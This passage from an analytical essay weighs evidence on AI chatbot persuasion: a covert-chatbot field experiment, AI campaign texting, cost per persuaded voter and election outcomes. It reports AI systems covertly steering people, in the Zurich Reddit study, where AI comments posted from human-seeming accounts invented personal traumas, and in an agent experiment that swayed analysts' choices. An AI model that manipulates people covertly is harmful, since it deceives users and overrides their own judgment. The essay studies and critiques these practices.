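With the standard deviation of 27 used throughout, the covert chatbot's effect would be about 0.9 points on a 0–100 scale and the open conversation's about 9.7, close to the 9.4-point average in the *Levers* experiments. The covert chatbot's failure therefore wasn't due to a policy that was unusually hard to argue about or to unusually stubborn participants.

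As a rough calculation, three equal groups would have about 1,050 people each, which gives a standard error of √(2 ÷ 1,050) ≈ 0.044 standard deviations for a comparison between two of them. The 95% interval around the estimate of 0.034 would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for first answers would narrow the interval, and dropout over eight weeks would widen it. The true effect of covert persuasion could be zero or several times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

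Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

### Dose, openness and focus

The experiment supports part of this conclusion, because it measured the average effect on users when the chatbot's subject has to come up first, which is the right quantity for judging this threat. But it didn't compare the same conversation inside and outside a survey. The open conversation was also forced exposure, and it had an effect of the usual size even though the participants had spent eight weeks using a chatbot in ordinary life. The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 comes from several differences between the two treatments.

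One is the **dose**. If the policy never came up in someone's chats, the modified chatbot behaved like the unmodified one and couldn't persuade that person. The average effect is then:

**average effect = share of users with whom the topic arose × effect on those users**

The same average of 0.034 could therefore come from very different situations.

| Share of users with whom the topic arose | Effect on those users (standard deviations) |
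|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.03 |

In the first row, covert persuasion is almost as effective as an open conversation but opportunities for it are rare, while in the last row there is an opportunity with every user but the effect is very small. The difference matters for predicting the effect on other subjects. Users might mention immigration or a presidential candidate far more often than one economic policy, especially before an election. The average effect would then rise a lot if the first row is correct and hardly at all if the last one is.

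The treatments also differed in how open the chatbot was about its aim, which affects both the user and the model. Users' knowledge of that aim probably doesn't explain why the open conversation worked better. Such knowledge roughly halved the change in opinion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* and made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs in *Just the facts*. If anything, it should have made the open conversation less effective.

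However, a model that has to hide its aim can't argue as directly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots promoted sponsored products to shoppers. About 61% of people chose a sponsored product when the model could persuade freely. The share was 55.5% when the researchers labelled the products and warned people in advance, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It fell to 40.7% when they told the model to conceal its persuasive intent.

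The third difference is **focus**. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to fit its case into a conversation the user had started for another reason. The chatbot probably had room for fewer facts, and the user may have wanted to get back to her question.

Covert influence can be strong when it concerns the task at hand. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"), from the news site Obozrevatel, describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated an advisory programme for farms with the help of an AI agent. The analysts faced four technical choices, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Analysts who already had a preference gave it up in 60%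 of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

Those analysts had asked for help with the decisions the agents were influencing, and many had no firm view beforehand. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than they would normally be. The results don't contradict Kalla's, but they make it hard to argue that covert persuasion is weak in general.

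Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than any effect the covert chatbot had in the first week. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those of the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers*, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain a month later, still four times the covert estimate.

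A fourth group could test forced exposure more directly, using a chatbot that openly offers to discuss the policy and lets users decline. If 5% accepted and moved by 0.36, the average effect across the group would be 0.018, smaller than the covert estimate. The average would exceed that estimate only if more than about 9% of users accepted.

Even a small average effect could matter if one company's chatbot had that effect across all its users, since 1 percentage point of 50 million users is half a million people. The effect might also grow over longer periods. If every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total after a year would be about 0.22. Both assumptions are doubtful, because users may hear the same arguments again and other people will give them opposing ones. The experiment makes a large effect within two months unlikely, but it doesn't settle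 Fisher's question about effects over years.

### Covert comments on Reddit

Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people who didn't know they were talking to an AI or taking part in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, which gives the forum its own public measure of persuasion.

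Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used accounts that looked human to post language models' replies to 1,061 posts. It tested three versions. The generic version responded only to the post. The personalised version also used another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, based on their earlier posts. The third used a model the team had trained on comments that earned deltas before the experiment, so that it would match the forum's style. A researcher read every comment before it went online. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the tactics in these comments, puts the total at more than 1,500 comments from 34 accounts.

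The researchers reported that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as those of human users. This was striking because the posters, unlike typical survey participants, were unpaid, had chosen their own topics and could ignore any comment. But people who post on this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do.

Deleted posts also weaken the comparison with humans. The team dropped posts that the posters or moderators later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

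No one randomly assigned posts to human commenters, either. Every AI comment was a serious attempt to persuade, but some people on the forum leave one-line replies or ask for clarification, which lowers the human average. A poster who was ready to change her mind might also have given a delta to a human if the AI hadn't replied. A better experiment would randomly choose which posts receive an AI comment, then compare how often posters in the two groups award a delta to anyone.

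The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the team planned to tell the forum once it was over. The moderators found out only after the posting had ended, so users had no chance to refuse. The moderators pointed out that the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI comments. They and many users also objected that the team had profiled people from their posts, and that some accounts had claimed painful experiences, including one that posed as a rape survivor. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, and that society needs to know how well such manipulation works.

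The first half of that reply applies to any covert experiment, so it can't justify this one by itself. The team could have tested the generic version without inventing a trauma or guessing anyone's ethnicity, and still learned whether AI comments earn deltas. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The results have therefore never been peer reviewed and are best treated as unconfirmed.

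### From conversations to people approached

Political campaigns can raise a topic themselves by sending the first message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how some did this before the 2026 midterms. A campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website. An AI agent then texts voters and uses this material to answer anyone who replies. One vendor, Convos.ai, scores each voter's support from 0 to 100, and campaigns can read the transcripts. At Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, a second bot checks the agent's answers before they go out.

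Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. To work out what the texts achieved, we have to separate the effect per conversation from the effect per person approached:

**effect per person approached = share who converse × effect per conversation**

If each conversation moved the voter by 10 points on a 0–100 scale, roughly as in *Levers*, the average effect would be 35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 × 10 ≈ 0.12 points per text. A survey experiment would measure the 10-point effect, but the campaign has to pay for all 3 million texts.

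The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each text went to a different person. If voters received several each, the effect per person would be larger than the effect per text.
- A "conversation" by text resembles one in a survey. Some may have been a single reply.
- People who answer campaign texts are as easy to persuade as paid participants.
- The text had no effect on anyone who didn't reply. It may have annoyed some of them, or reminded them to vote.

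The assumed effect of 10 points per conversation is probably the weakest assumption for an election campaign. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chats had a combined effect of only about 2.9 points on the candidate scale. An effect of 3 points per conversation would mean about 0.035 points per text.

The reply rate was similarly low for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia. His campaign sent 23,000 AI texts, and about 400 recipients (1.7%) had a conversation. Santalucia, who sells Vector's service, says 10% to 20% of people who reply to its texts stay for at least an hour, far longer than the average survey chat. CBS News reports no independent check of that figure. If the figure is right, a small group of voters gets much more exposure than any participant in *Levers* did, though these voters may already have been sympathetic.

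Vector or its clients could measure the effect properly by withholding the texts from a random tenth of the voter list, then having a separate polling firm survey both groups without mentioning the texts. The comparison would cover everyone approached, including people who never replied. But to detect a true effect of 0.12 points, they would need almost 290,000 completed surveys per group, assuming the standard deviation of 16.2 used earlier for adjusted ratings. Comparing official turnout records would be cheaper.

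### The cost of a persuaded voter

Campaigns can compare methods by what they spend to change one person's mind:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to take part ÷ share of participants persuaded**

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) looked at both parts of this ratio. One of its experiments measured immigration attitudes among 5,198 people recruited through Prolific. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified itself as an AI, made the case for immigration using a prompt based on training materials for human canvassers. The chatbot and a traditional form of human persuasion both shifted attitudes compared with a placebo, immediately and five weeks later. The researchers couldn't distinguish the two effects at either point.

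If chatbots persuade about as well as humans, they can save money only through cheaper delivery. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports the team's estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people, so they are much higher than the few cents it costs to generate a conversation. A saving of 25% to 52% would matter to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the price of the model alone would suggest.

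The estimate is sensitive to both parts of the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a text costs 3 cents. Vector's figures imply about 86 texts per conversation, which would cost $2.57. If conversations persuade 10% of the people who have them, each persuaded voter costs about $26. If they persuade 2%, the cost is about $129, more than the traditional methods. Neither figure includes staff, the vendor's fee or the model.

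Chen, Kalla and colleagues based their estimate on older models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, newer models were more persuasive than campaign adverts. A more persuasive model can't make more people answer the first text, but it lowers the cost of each persuaded voter. If a new model is 50% more persuasive and reaching people costs the same, the cost per persuaded voter falls by a third.

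### The missing effects in elections

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects this bottleneck to last. He accepts that models are persuasive in experiments but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and arguing that their results don't carry over to the real world.

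Much of his evidence comes from the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. He reasons that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign texted replied. He also attributes Santalucia's figure for hour-long chats to that campaign, but it comes from Vector.

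The adverts are poor evidence about conversation because they were mostly pictures and videos, which viewers could not question or answer. Many showed scenes too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, and may have struck voters as manipulative. A party's result also depends on the economy, its candidates and the mood of the country, and polls often miss by a few points for reasons unrelated to advertising. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether Republicans would have done better or worse without the adverts.

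The chats are closer to what the experiments tested, but there were too few of them to show up in a poll or election result. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had the same effect as the pro-Harris chat in the American election experiment (2.13 percentage points), they would have changed about 750 votes across all of the firm's campaigns. We would therefore expect no visible swing even if chats work as well in the field as in surveys. The missing swing supports Tadepalli's point that AI can't make people listen, but not his stronger claim that the experimental effects disappear outside the laboratory.

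Covert foreign campaigns are his other main example. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA describes a similar pattern before the midterms, when three groups of China-linked accounts on X got attention mostly from their own circles.

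This is fairly good evidence that cheap text doesn't create an audience. It is weaker evidence about the most successful operations, because researchers can only assess the ones they find. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and others may have been stopped quietly. A lack of known successes should lower our estimate of the danger somewhat, but less than if every operation eventually came to light.

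Tadepalli also suggests that people who agree to take part in such experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of many topics in *Levers*, but Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who called those theories extremely important to their worldview. Attention seems to explain the gap between experiments and elections better than weak beliefs do.

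On balance, Simon's version of the argument fits the evidence best. The effect of a conversation appears to be real, but few people will have one with a campaign's chatbot, though that could change. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, told CBS News that some voters who wouldn't talk to a canvasser may be willing to talk to a chatbot. Companies with popular chatbots already have the attention that campaigns lack, but Kalla's result suggests that this attention is hard to turn into political influence unless users raise the subject.

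### Persuasion among people who talk to each other

Wardle and colleagues argue that randomised trials reduce persuasion to one person's reaction to one stimulus, and so leave out the relationships and social context through which people interpret what they hear. A larger field experiment would still leave these out if it treated each voter separately. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to keep running trials but combine them with other methods.

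In the DebunkBot transcripts, Wardle and colleagues found that some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Others may see a chatbot as an authority with access to all available knowledge, or as the voice of a biased company. Wardle and colleagues point out that such ideas vary between communities and cultures. People in two places could therefore respond very differently to the same chatbot, and an average across both would not describe the response in either place. Researchers could test this by asking people, before the conversation begins, what they think a chatbot is and whose interests it serves.

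Trials that assign individuals can also miss effects that occur after the chat. Suppose the city's chatbot talks to one resident in ten and raises these users' support for the charge by 8 points. They then repeat its arguments at home and at work, which raises everyone else's support by 1 point. Average support across the city rises by 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 points, and more than half of that comes from people who never used the chatbot. Comparing users with their neighbours would give an estimate of 8 − 1 = 7 points per user, or 0.7 points across the city. The experiment could instead overestimate the lasting effect if friends and family talk most users out of their new opinion after the final survey.

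To capture these effects, the city could randomly assign whole neighbourhoods, offering the chatbot to residents in half of them and surveying people in all of them, whether or not they had used it. It would need many neighbourhoods, because people who live near each other tend to have similar views, so 1,000 residents of one neighbourhood provide much less information than 1,000 spread across fifty. Some people would also talk to friends and colleagues from other neighbourhoods, and the comparison would then understate the full effect.
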